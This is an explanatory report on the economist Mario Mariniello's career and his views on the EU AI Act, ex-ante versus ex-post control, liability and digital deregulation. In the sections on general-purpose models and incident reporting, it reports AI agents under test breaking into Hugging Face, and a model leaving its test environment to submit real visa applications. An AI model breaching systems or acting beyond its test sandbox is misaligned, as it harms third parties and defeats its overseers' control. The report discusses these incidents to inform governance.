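# Mario Mariniello on the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

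## Mariniello's career, the 2022 textbook and the laws at issue

Mario Mariniello is a competition economist and a senior fellow at Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels. He writes about how the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence and digital markets. He has spent much of his career at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which drafts rules in these areas and enforces many of them.

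Mariniello thinks Europe's weak performance in AI has little to do with regulation. In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), he warned that looser rules would weaken people's protection for little economic benefit. He does want companies to have fewer duties before an AI product reaches the market (ex-ante rules), but more monitoring, court review and liability once it is in use (ex-post control). He would also make the largest technology companies prove that their acquisitions do not harm competition. He would give part of the Commission's enforcement work to an independent agency, because he doubts that a political body can apply the law even-handedly under pressure from Washington and European capitals.

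### Career

Mariniello earned degrees in political science and economics, then a doctorate in industrial organisation at the European University Institute in Florence in 2008. Industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, including why some markets end up with a single seller, how dominant firms keep rivals out, and how mergers affect prices and innovation. According to his current Bruegel staff biography, *Mario Mariniello*, he added a philosophy degree from KU Leuven in 2025.

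From 2007 to 2012 he belonged to the Chief Economist Team at DG Competition, the Commission department responsible for antitrust and merger control. An older version of Bruegel's biography, also titled *Mario Mariniello*, mentions his economic analysis of technology and transport cases. Such work involves two ways of controlling companies. Firms planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for clearance before closing the deal. A dominant firm can change its prices or contract terms without permission, but the Commission can investigate afterwards, impose a fine and defend its decision in court. Mariniello's proposals for AI lean towards investigation after the fact, and his years in antitrust may partly explain this.

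He first joined Bruegel in October 2012, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mario Mariniello*, and worked there on competition policy and regulation. He then returned to the Commission as Digital Adviser at the European Political Strategy Centre, the in-house think tank that directly advised Jean-Claude Juncker, Commission president from 2014 to 2019, and the commissioners. There he led the work on the Digital Single Market, the programme to remove national barriers to online trade and services. Mariniello has therefore worked both on the Commission's individual cases and close to its political leadership, which gives some weight to his later claim that the two roles are hard to reconcile.

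He was back at Bruegel by March 2021, when he signed his *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests* (2021). As a senior fellow, he launched and led the Future of Work and Inclusive Growth project, which studied how AI affects welfare systems and the number and quality of jobs. His publications from these years include pieces on gig workers' rights and on which platforms the Digital Markets Act would cover. He also proposed a taxonomy of workplace biometric technologies, which use AI to draw inferences about people from data about their bodies. The taxonomy sorted them by what employers use them for, and the AI Act classifies most systems similarly.

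After the textbook came out in 2022, he worked at the Commission again. A short biography at Brink News places him in the Commission's unit on the future of work, and College of Europe's *Mario Mariniello* describes his job as working on the use of AI in workplaces, at the department for employment. He next appears as a non-resident fellow at Bruegel, the title printed with Mariniello's *The EU's digital deregulation push*, which reprints the summary of a paper from November 2025. Bruegel's *Our researchers* still listed him as a non-resident fellow on 27 June 2026. By 24 November 2026 he was a senior fellow again, according to Bruegel's *Microeconomic policies*. He was therefore a non-resident fellow when he published his two long policy briefs of 2026, on enforcement in March and on AI regulation in June.

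Mariniello also teaches a course on the digital economy at the College of Europe in Natolin, Poland. On 7 January 2026, he and his Bruegel colleague Bertin Martens discussed the Commission's plans to simplify its technology rules on the think tank's podcast, in the episode *AI, data and Europe's quest to simplify*. His Bruegel page also lists an event on 6 October 2026 about AI, jobs and growth in developing economies, a discussion of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, but does not specify his role.

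### The textbook

Oxford University Press published Mariniello's *Digital Economic Policy* in July 2022. The textbook is for students who may one day advise an EU policymaker on digital affairs, and it combines economic theory with an account of what the EU was doing at the time. It has fifteen chapters in four parts, according to the contents listed by the bookseller BiggerBooks. The first part describes the digital economy in Europe, including the effect of the Covid-19 pandemic. The second covers infrastructure, broadly defined to include data, digital government and cybersecurity as well as telecoms networks. The third covers online platforms, liability for content, e-commerce and the sharing economy. The fourth, on digital society, covers topics including employment, inequality, disinformation and artificial intelligence. An appendix teaches the microeconomics that readers without an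 economics degree will need.

In the book, Mariniello argues that authorities must help define the rules of new digital markets before problems "cement". Platform economics helps explain why timing matters. A marketplace becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and to sellers as more buyers join, so a modest early lead can grow until nearly everyone uses the same service. By then potential rivals have given up, and customers who leave would lose contacts, reviews or purchase histories. If a regulator waits for clear proof of harm, a fine may change very little because customers have no competitor to switch to.

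Mariniello has another reason for acting early, which is more about politics than efficiency. Whoever shapes the rules as they are being written gains influence over the economy and society for years, so interested parties put heavy pressure on digital policymakers. He returned to this in 2025, when he asked the Commission to state openly who gains and who loses from each change to its digital rules.

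Regulators know least about a technology early on, as AI shows. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024), whose subtitle asks whether the law was "premature or precocious", recounts that the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The EU adopted it in June 2024, almost two years after the textbook appeared. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models that the Commission's draft had lacked. The book's AI chapter therefore records a view formed when the law was still a proposal and few people outside the field had used a large language model, so it is poor evidence of what Mariniello thinks about the Act as it stands.

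In the 2022 textbook, Mariniello argues that legislators should settle the rules while a market is young. In the 2026 briefs, he favors lighter duties before a product's release. The two positions are compatible, because a legislature can decide early in a market's development to supervise products mainly after they launch.

### Three laws and their enforcers

Most of Mariniello's recent work concerns three EU regulations, which apply directly in all member states. He compares them in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), and chose them because the Commission plays a large part in enforcing each one. Under many other EU digital laws, national authorities do nearly all the investigating and fining.

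The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds the fewest companies. It applies to gatekeepers, large firms with entrenched power over a core service such as online search, a social network, an operating system or an app store. The Commission decides which firms qualify. Gatekeepers must follow a list of obligations meant to keep markets open and fair. For instance, they may not rank their own products above those of rivals in search results. National authorities can help investigate, but only the Commission can impose sanctions. The maximum fine is 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

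The Commission and national regulators share enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal and harmful content online. The Commission alone enforces the special duties of very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. These companies must take down illegal content, assess the wider risks from harmful content on their services, and act to reduce those risks. They must also keep a public database of the advertisements they carry and give approved researchers access to internal data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their global annual turnover. National authorities supervise smaller services, mostly over illegal content.

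The AI Act covers AI systems in general, whatever the size of the company behind them. Mariniello describes it as modelled on product-safety law. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system, with others for deployers, who use it in their work, and for distributors. How much each must do depends on the risk:

- The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
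- High-risk AI systems are allowed, but under strict conditions that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product or if people use it in a sensitive area such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure.
- Some other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and generated images, audio, video and text need a machine-readable mark.
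- Everything else, a spam filter for example, faces few or no specific duties.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models have their own rules because a model that can write a poem or rank job applicants has no single purpose to classify. Their providers must, among other things, adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and providers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises these providers, while national authorities generally oversee high-risk systems. One product can involve both. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on another company's language model, the AI Office supervises the model's provider, a national authority supervises the software firm, and the employer who buys the tool has duties as a deployer.

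The Commission can fine GPAI providers up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Act's highest penalty, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates* also gives this figure. A company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €10 billion for a first offence under the DMA, €6 billion under the DSA, and €3 billion for breaching the GPAI duties.

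### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has recently changed the dates of some of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU data and AI rules. The part on AI became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation kept the Act's risk tiers, and its main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, the first of which would have applied six days later. It also added new bans and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

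The European Commission's official *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. The table adds details on enforcement and the new bans from Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, on the marking of generated content from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and on older GPAI models from Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

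| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of banned practices; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual deepfakes and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
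| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices |

At the start of December 2026, the bans are in force and the Commission can fine the provider of a new general-purpose model. An employer who uses AI to screen job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties apply, and a maker of medical devices has more than a year and a half. These duties make up most of the Act's ex-ante rules, the part Mariniello most wants to lighten. No company has yet had to comply with them, so any estimate of their cost to business or the harm they prevent is a forecast.

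## Controlling AI risks before and after release

In *The right balance*, a June 2026 policy brief for Bruegel, Mariniello proposed lighter rules for AI before release in exchange for stronger control afterwards. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. He wants to curb harm without stifling the market.

Ex-ante rules make every company with a high-risk product pay for risk assessment and documentation, including the many whose products would never have hurt anyone. Ex-post control puts more of the cost on companies whose products cause harm. It also lets authorities and judges examine what a product did instead of relying on its maker's forecast.

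Such forecasts are least reliable for uses that nobody planned. In his March article for Bruegel, Mariniello explained that most of the Act's requirements depend on the risk a product is likely to pose when used for its intended purpose, so they may not cover harmful uses outside that purpose. He gave the example of "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, and said the harms of AI agents are still unclear. He also warned that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately, and that authorities might need better tools to monitor AI. The Act's new ban on non-consensual deepfakes took effect more than eight months after his article. An authority with a general power to act against harmful products could, in principle, have acted sooner.

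*Europe still needs to do more to provide real artificial intelligence reassurance*, which Bruegel published on 16 September, shifts Mariniello's emphasis slightly. It presents supervision and liability as additions to a system based on risk assessment before sale, whereas in June he had presented them as one side of an exchange. By September the EU had postponed the high-risk duties, which gave companies their side of that exchange at least temporarily, but it had not agreed on any new AI liability rules to give the public its side.

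AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is the one partial exception. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when monitoring and incident-reporting duties began to apply to it. The design duties start two years later.

### A CV-screening tool under both systems

A hypothetical case shows what the trade would change. A small software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with career gaps. A large employer uses it on 2,000 applications, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from equally qualified women. The tool shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women.

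From December 2027, before the software company can sell such a tool, the present Act will require it to set up a risk-management process, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the tool keep automatic logs and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. For recruitment tools, the company assesses its own compliance, with no outside inspector. A careful company would probably find the problem with career gaps at this stage, but it is possible to complete the same paperwork carelessly and miss it.

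After the sale, someone has to notice that the software shortlists men more often than women. The large employer could, because chance would almost never produce such a gap among 2,000 applicants. An employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants would see ten men and six women on its shortlist, which could easily be luck. Only the software company or a regulator can detect the bias reliably, by pooling results from many employers.

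National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines once a product is on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). But they need a reason to investigate this tool among thousands, and incident reports may not provide one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft reporting guidance, notes that companies would have to report violations of fundamental rights only if they were serious and affected many people. A company would therefore not have to report that its tool had unfairly rejected one applicant.

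That applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision, and can complain to the authority. Neither step brings her any money, and a fine would go to the state. She would have to sue the employer under equality law to get compensation. Under EU rules, if she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. But the employer holds the facts she needs, and in the Meister case of 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or on what criteria. A judge may, however, count a complete refusal to disclose information against the employer.

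Even with the figures, causation is hard to prove. At the men's success rate, the tool would have shortlisted 200 women, so its bias kept 80 women off the shortlist. It rejected 880 women in total, so the chance that any one of them is among those 80 is about one in eleven. If a court required each claimant to prove that she was probably rejected because of bias, it would dismiss every individual claim, although the tool had harmed 80 women.

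Under a system like the one Mariniello proposes, a company selling hiring software might file a short declaration before sale instead of a full set of documents. A regulator would then collect results from many employers and test them for bias. A rejected applicant could ask a court to order disclosure, and the court could presume that the software's bias affected her. Whoever was at fault would pay, whether the software company for training the model badly or the employer for ignoring warnings about it.

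Mariniello's trade works only if legislators keep the ex-ante duties that make later investigation possible, even if they cut some that prevent harm directly. If they dropped the logging duty, for example, nobody could later reconstruct how the tool ranked people, and the regulator and the applicant would both lose their evidence.

### Who can claim compensation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) argues that the directive turns compliance risk into litigation risk for every firm selling digital products in Europe, but this is true only for some harms.

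Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that her claim is likely to be true. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, so the directive does not cover discrimination.

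The AI Liability Directive was meant to help with other harms. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

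| Who suffers the harm | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software | Can claim without proving fault | Would have eased proof in a fault-based claim |
| An applicant rejected by a biased CV tool | No claim | Would have eased proof in a fault-based claim |
| A company whose servers an AI agent breaks into | No claim | Might have eased proof of causation |

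The withdrawal also left a gap in the AI Act. Its drafters gave victims few remedies because they expected the liability directive to provide them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. Consumer groups and similar bodies can sue on behalf of many people, which would suit the 80 women in the example, but such cases are expensive and hard to fund. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* warns that small firms could face high compliance costs while many victims get little redress in practice and each country sets its own liability rules. Mariniello's proposal addresses the first two problems, but the EU would have to pass a shared liability law to address the third.

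Parliament is divided on whether to try again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a good argument for strict liability in general, but product liability law already covers that sort of harm. The dispute matters more for people like the rejected applicant, who has lost an opportunity and may never find out why. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the case for new legislation with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

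Reviving the directive would also create a problem for Mariniello's trade between rules before release and liability afterwards. Under the withdrawn proposal, a victim suing the provider of a high-risk system would generally have had to show that the provider had breached specific duties in the AI Act, such as those on training data or human oversight. If legislators removed those duties, judges would need another standard of fault. Strict liability would avoid this problem, but careful companies would also have to pay damages.

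### Harm that money cannot repair

Some academics wanted to rely on liability even more than Mariniello does. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, written while the Act was still under negotiation, criticises the Act's duties on data quality and human oversight and proposes liability as the main way to regulate AI. Mariniello is more cautious and would reduce the ex-ante burden but keep part of it.

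Liability deters a company only to the extent that it has assets to lose. Suppose a start-up with €2 million in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance of causing €20 million of damage. The expected damage is €200,000, so a €50,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But the start-up can lose no more than €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €20,000, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Liability therefore works worst for small companies, which are also the ones Mariniello most worries about subjecting to heavy ex-ante rules. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would want to inspect products before covering them, which would bring back some ex-ante control in private hands.

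Timing is a harder problem because some harms cannot be put right afterwards. An employer can at least partly compensate a rejected applicant, but no company can compensate people who have died, and the damage from a serious attack on a power grid or a hospital network may exceed what any company can pay. Mariniello accepts this reasoning in competition policy, where he wants the largest technology companies to prove that an acquisition is harmless before they complete it, partly because authorities struggle to undo mergers. The same reasoning would support light duties for products whose harm people can notice and put right, and strict checks before release for other products. The trade he proposes is therefore more convincing for recruitment software than for the most capable general-purpose models.

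### General-purpose models and the Hugging Face breach

General-purpose models fit badly into a law that regulates AI by its intended purpose, so legislators gave them separate duties after ChatGPT appeared. Mariniello's colleague Bertin Martens wrote for Bruegel in March 2024 that people can adapt such models to an almost infinite range of purposes, so nobody can assess all the risks or write rules for every use. The Act's general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights is meant to address this. Martens reported that one of the law's architects in Parliament thought this mixture of product safety and fundamental rights was poorly suited to AI models.

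This supports Mariniello's case for more control after release. If a model's provider cannot predict that a customer will build a biased CV tool on it, a longer risk assessment before release will not help much, but monitoring afterwards might. The Commission can now investigate and fine GPAI providers, although an official told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with them. Individuals and businesses can also report suspected breaches through an online complaint tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

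Days before those powers took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came from a test, so a regulator that waited for a product to go on sale would have acted too late. Hugging Face also could not claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, because it is a company. Preventing such a breach requires secure test environments and close monitoring inside the laboratory. Lighter rules for the largest developers would be a mistake if they weakened these ex-ante measures.

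### Incident reports and a "common floor"

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For high-risk systems the usual deadline is 15 days, but providers have only two days to report disrupted infrastructure. Draft guidance described by Freshfields would have providers send an initial report even if they cannot tell by then whether the disruption is irreversible.

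OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. But the EU does not require an independent outside investigation, and Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act covered this incident but might not cover the next one. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* points out that the draft EU guidance assumes a single AI system with a single failure. When several agents interact, however, a chain of small errors can do serious damage even if none of them looks reportable on its own.

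On 9 November, Mariniello called for a global compact on incident reporting, led by Europe. *Europe should lead on a global AI incident reporting compact*, published by Bruegel, proposes a "common floor" for sharing information about AI failures, which he believes would improve safety and could help offset major risks. Countries could still demand more than this minimum. The AI Act obliges companies to report to authorities within the EU, whereas under a compact, governments would agree on what everyone must share. Paris or Singapore could then be warned about a failure in California. Since many leading developers are American, the floor would have little effect unless Washington also applied it to them.

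Anthropic's recent experience illustrates one choice the negotiators would face. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in tests in May and August, one of the company's models was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When that version failed to load, the model found the real form online and ended up submitting 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Because the episode caused no apparent harm, it would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A floor that covered only actual harm would also exclude it, even though other developers would want to know that an AI system had left its test environment and acted on a government website.

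Mariniello could build on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which offers 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries adapt them to their own laws. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of failures and near misses. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The White House has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. A voluntary scheme would leave that choice with them, and they have the most reason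 not to report their most embarrassing failures.

### Schrepel's adaptive rules

Incident reports would also help with a different reform, adaptive law, which the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argued for in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) in response to calls for a pause in the Act. He thinks a pause only delays rigid rules. He wants legislators to build in ways to track the law's good and bad effects and to change the rules as those effects emerge. For example, the duties that apply to recruitment tools could shrink if the tools turned out to cause little discrimination, and the rules for testing could tighten if AI agents kept escaping from tests.

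Schrepel's and Mariniello's proposals both depend on reliable information about what AI does in use. Mariniello would give that information to regulators and courts so they can deal with individual products, while Schrepel would also use it to revise the law. Adaptive rules would have helped with nudification tools, which the EU could address only by amending the Act.

In his March article for Bruegel, though, Mariniello suggested that frequent rule changes can discourage investment by creating uncertainty. He thinks this is happening in China, which keeps issuing decrees to deal with new problems such as deepfakes, although Chinese AI has done well anyway. Schrepel's approach could reduce that uncertainty if the law stated in advance what evidence would trigger a change. Liability also creates uncertainty, since companies may not learn what counts as a defect or a fault until a court has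 ruled.

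## Lighter rules, market power and European competitiveness

The Commission wants to simplify EU digital rules mainly because compliance costs companies money. The day after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Bruegel published Mariniello's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), which offers a way to test such reforms. He separates a reform's efficiency effect, the change in the total value an economy produces, from its distributive effect, the change in who receives that value or bears the costs. Most reforms have both. He thinks the Commission usually acknowledges only the efficiency effect, which lets it avoid telling anyone that they will lose.

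### Total value and who receives it

In Mariniello's model, value includes both competitiveness and "digital fairness". People want both, and regulation contributes to both. He measures competitiveness by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. Digital fairness includes privacy, online safety, consumer protection and ethical standards for AI. A reform has an efficiency effect if the sum of the two rises, and a distributive effect if either one falls.

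Legislators can increase both productivity and fairness by fixing badly designed rules. For example, letting a company report a data breach once, instead of to several authorities, saves it money without reducing anyone's protection. Once legislators have removed all such waste, they can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

One of his examples is an online shop that charges more to customers who are willing to pay more. Suppose three people want a product that costs the shop €20 to supply. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at €60. If it can work out from browsing data what each person would pay, it charges each of them that amount.

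| | One price of €60 | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who values the product at €90 | Gains €30 | Pays €90, gains nothing |
| Buyer who values it at €60 | Gains nothing | Pays €60, gains nothing |
| Buyer who values it at €40 | Does not buy | Pays €40, gains nothing |
| Shop's profit | €80 | €130 |
| Total value | €110 | €130 |

If a reform gave the shop this data, the shop would gain €50 and its customers would lose €30, a net gain of €20. Mariniello argues that legislators should admit they are choosing this trade-off, not that they must always forbid it.

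He makes a similar point in reply to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's plans. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. Mariniello argues that the law raises this cost by design, because it allows companies to process only the data they need. He also cites a study of e-commerce in which removing gender bias from AI predictions raised costs by 8% to 10%. He argues that this increase comes from treating men and women equally, and that better drafting would not remove it.

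This fairly answers anyone who treats the whole 20% as waste, but Mariniello does not estimate how much of it is waste, which a reformer needs to know. His paper suggests that some of it is. It quotes Draghi's estimates that GDPR compliance costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 a year and large organisations up to €10 million. A €500,000 bill would be 5% of sales for a firm that sells €10 million a year, while a €10 million bill would be 0.1% for one that sells €10 billion. Mariniello also cites evidence that markets for web technology became more concentrated after the GDPR took effect.

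Mariniello's model adds productivity and fairness together, which requires putting a value on privacy. He bases that value on the median voter's preferences, and cites surveys in which Germans value online privacy more than Americans do. This is a weakness of the model, because a median voter who faces little risk of discrimination might accept a reform that badly hurts a minority, and minorities are among the people Mariniello wants the Commission to consider.

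His practical demands do not depend on the model. He looked at 14 major digital initiatives since 2019 and found no mention of a possible negative effect on growth in any of the Commission's impact assessments. The Commission did no full impact assessment of the Omnibus, saying there was no time. The accompanying 207-page staff document has little more than a page on who would gain or lose from one of the Omnibus's most disputed changes, a narrower definition of personal data. Mariniello wants at least a short, sound analysis of each reform's likely losers. He also wants the Commission to stop setting targets in advance, such as a 25% cut in reporting duties for large companies.

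### The Digital Omnibus

Mariniello published *The European Commission’s Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (Bruegel, 2025) six days before the official proposals. He responded to ideas then in circulation and called for the Commission to drop the riskiest. He returned to several of them in March 2026. The table applies his two questions to the main changes.

| Change | Who gains | Who could lose |
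|---|---|---|
| Some pseudonymised data no longer counts as personal | AI developers, who get more training data | People whom another company could still identify |
| Developers may use sensitive data more freely to train AI | AI developers | People whose religion or sexual orientation an algorithm uses against them |
| Developers who judge their own system not to be high-risk need not register it | Those developers | Anyone who wants to check that judgement |
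| More fully automated decisions become legal | Employers and other users of AI | Workers whom software dismisses |
| Companies may refuse some requests for personal data | Companies that hold the data | Workers who need it for a legal dispute |

Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names. A company that receives coded medical records may be unable to tell whose they are, while another company with more information could work it out. Algorithms can also often infer sensitive data even when it is hidden. Mariniello gives the example of inferring a person's gender from their salary or browsing history.

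He also doubted that Europe would get much in return. Large American firms already have a strong hold over European users and might benefit most from looser data rules. Because competitiveness is relative, European companies could then improve and still fall further behind. He welcomed some of the package, including a single place to report cyber incidents, simpler paperwork for small firms, and browser signals that would spare people from repeated cookie banners. In the longer run, he would like to replace reliance on users' consent with protection that applies whatever they choose.

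Other critics found the package too timid. Draghi wanted a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, and Mariniello's colleague Bertin Martens thinks the Omnibus falls short of transformative reform. Mariniello also wants structural change, but says it needs evidence and proper consultation, which take time.

The Commission had split the package into two proposals. The one on AI became law in July 2026, although EU governments had put the registration duty back in their negotiating position that March. The other, which contains the GDPR changes that worried Mariniello most, did not pass with it.

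That law gave Draghi much of what he had asked for on AI. In the same September speech, he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The rules were also postponed because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. But legislators will learn little about the drawbacks during the delay, because companies do not yet have to comply. In Mariniello's terms, the delay has a distributive effect, because providers save money while job applicants go without protection.

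### How much of the gap is due to regulation

In his March 2026 article for Bruegel, Mariniello argued that Europe's weakness in AI comes from older industrial choices. Europe had concentrated on mid-tech industries such as cars. Its share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the United States' share fell from 55% to 53%. The GDPR took effect only in 2018, and the AI Act came later.

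These figures show that the gap is older than the laws people now blame for it. Because they stop in 2013, they cannot show whether those laws have widened it. Europe also already had some regulation in 2003, since an earlier EU data protection directive dated from 1995.

Mariniello's other main evidence is China. He cited an estimate that its best models were only two months behind American ones, although Chinese companies face strict rules on content, training data and moving data abroad. So a country can regulate AI heavily and still do well at it. The rules may still hold Chinese companies back, however, because China has advantages that may outweigh their effect. Mariniello points out that industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and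 around $50 billion in EU countries.

Regulation may be one cause of the large investment gap, because investors put less money into a market if they expect costly rules there. Mariniello's November paper cites Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), who found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. He also cites a European Investment Bank survey in which 44% of companies called uncertainty a major obstacle to investment, while a smaller but still substantial share, 32%, saw regulation as an obstacle.

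Critics of EU rules put more weight on small firms. Sánchez de la Cruz (2025), in *Europe’s TechReg Paradox*, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act burden these firms disproportionately and make it harder for them to grow. The think tank ICLE (2026) wants the Commission, in reviewing its digital rules, to assess whether each law achieves its aims at the lowest effective cost, and to count effects on innovation and competition. Mariniello could accept most of this. He agrees that fixed compliance costs favour large companies, and that most of these costs in Europe come from national laws, which an EU Omnibus cannot simplify.

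He even says the AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems may be unnecessary, because developers already compete hard on accuracy and he expects the market to reward it. This holds for errors that customers notice, but small employers could easily miss a bias in recruitment software.

Mariniello makes a good case that looser rules would not bring Europe level with the United States. His evidence is weaker on whether they would help individual start-ups, for which even a modest saving could matter.

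### Adoption, sovereignty and protectionism

Removing regulation cannot be the main solution if other problems matter more. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths*, which Mariniello wrote for Bruegel in February 2026, proposes that Europe worry less about developing the most advanced models and more about using them well. European firms could adapt small models to their own data. A manufacturer might train one on its maintenance records to predict when a machine will fail. Mariniello also proposes incentives for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

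Mariniello thinks a lead in developing models does not last, because computing quickly becomes more efficient and developers cannot stop others from learning from their work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly learned from others' work through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He also thinks a developer's nationality matters less than the law it has to obey. A European company can build a biased model too, and will follow the rules if breaking them costs enough.

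This strategy depends on continued access to good models. Distillation works only if the leading developer lets outsiders use its model. If that developer kept its best system to itself, or its government restricted exports, rivals could not distill it and European factories would have nothing new to adopt. Mariniello's safeguards are open-source AI and enough European computing capacity to keep the economy running in a disruption. They would protect Europe if access were suddenly cut off, but it might still slowly fall behind.

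In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) rejects the idea that Europe can thrive by building foreign frontier models into its factories. She also objects to giving American cloud companies energy and permits in return for access. By contrast, Calcara (2026) largely shares Mariniello's view. He argues that more of the value in AI is moving to applications, and that Europe should specialise in trusted applications for particular industries.

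Policy has moved some way towards "buy European". On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package on chips, AI, cloud computing and open source (*Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty*, 2026). The package would reserve some government cloud contracts for European providers, according to the CER's *Should the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026). Mariniello responded eight days later in *To achieve tech sovereignty, Europe must not mimic its rivals*, published by Bruegel, arguing that Europe was copying American and Chinese protectionism, which would raise costs and invite retaliation. A government that excludes foreign bidders has fewer offers to choose from and will often pay more.

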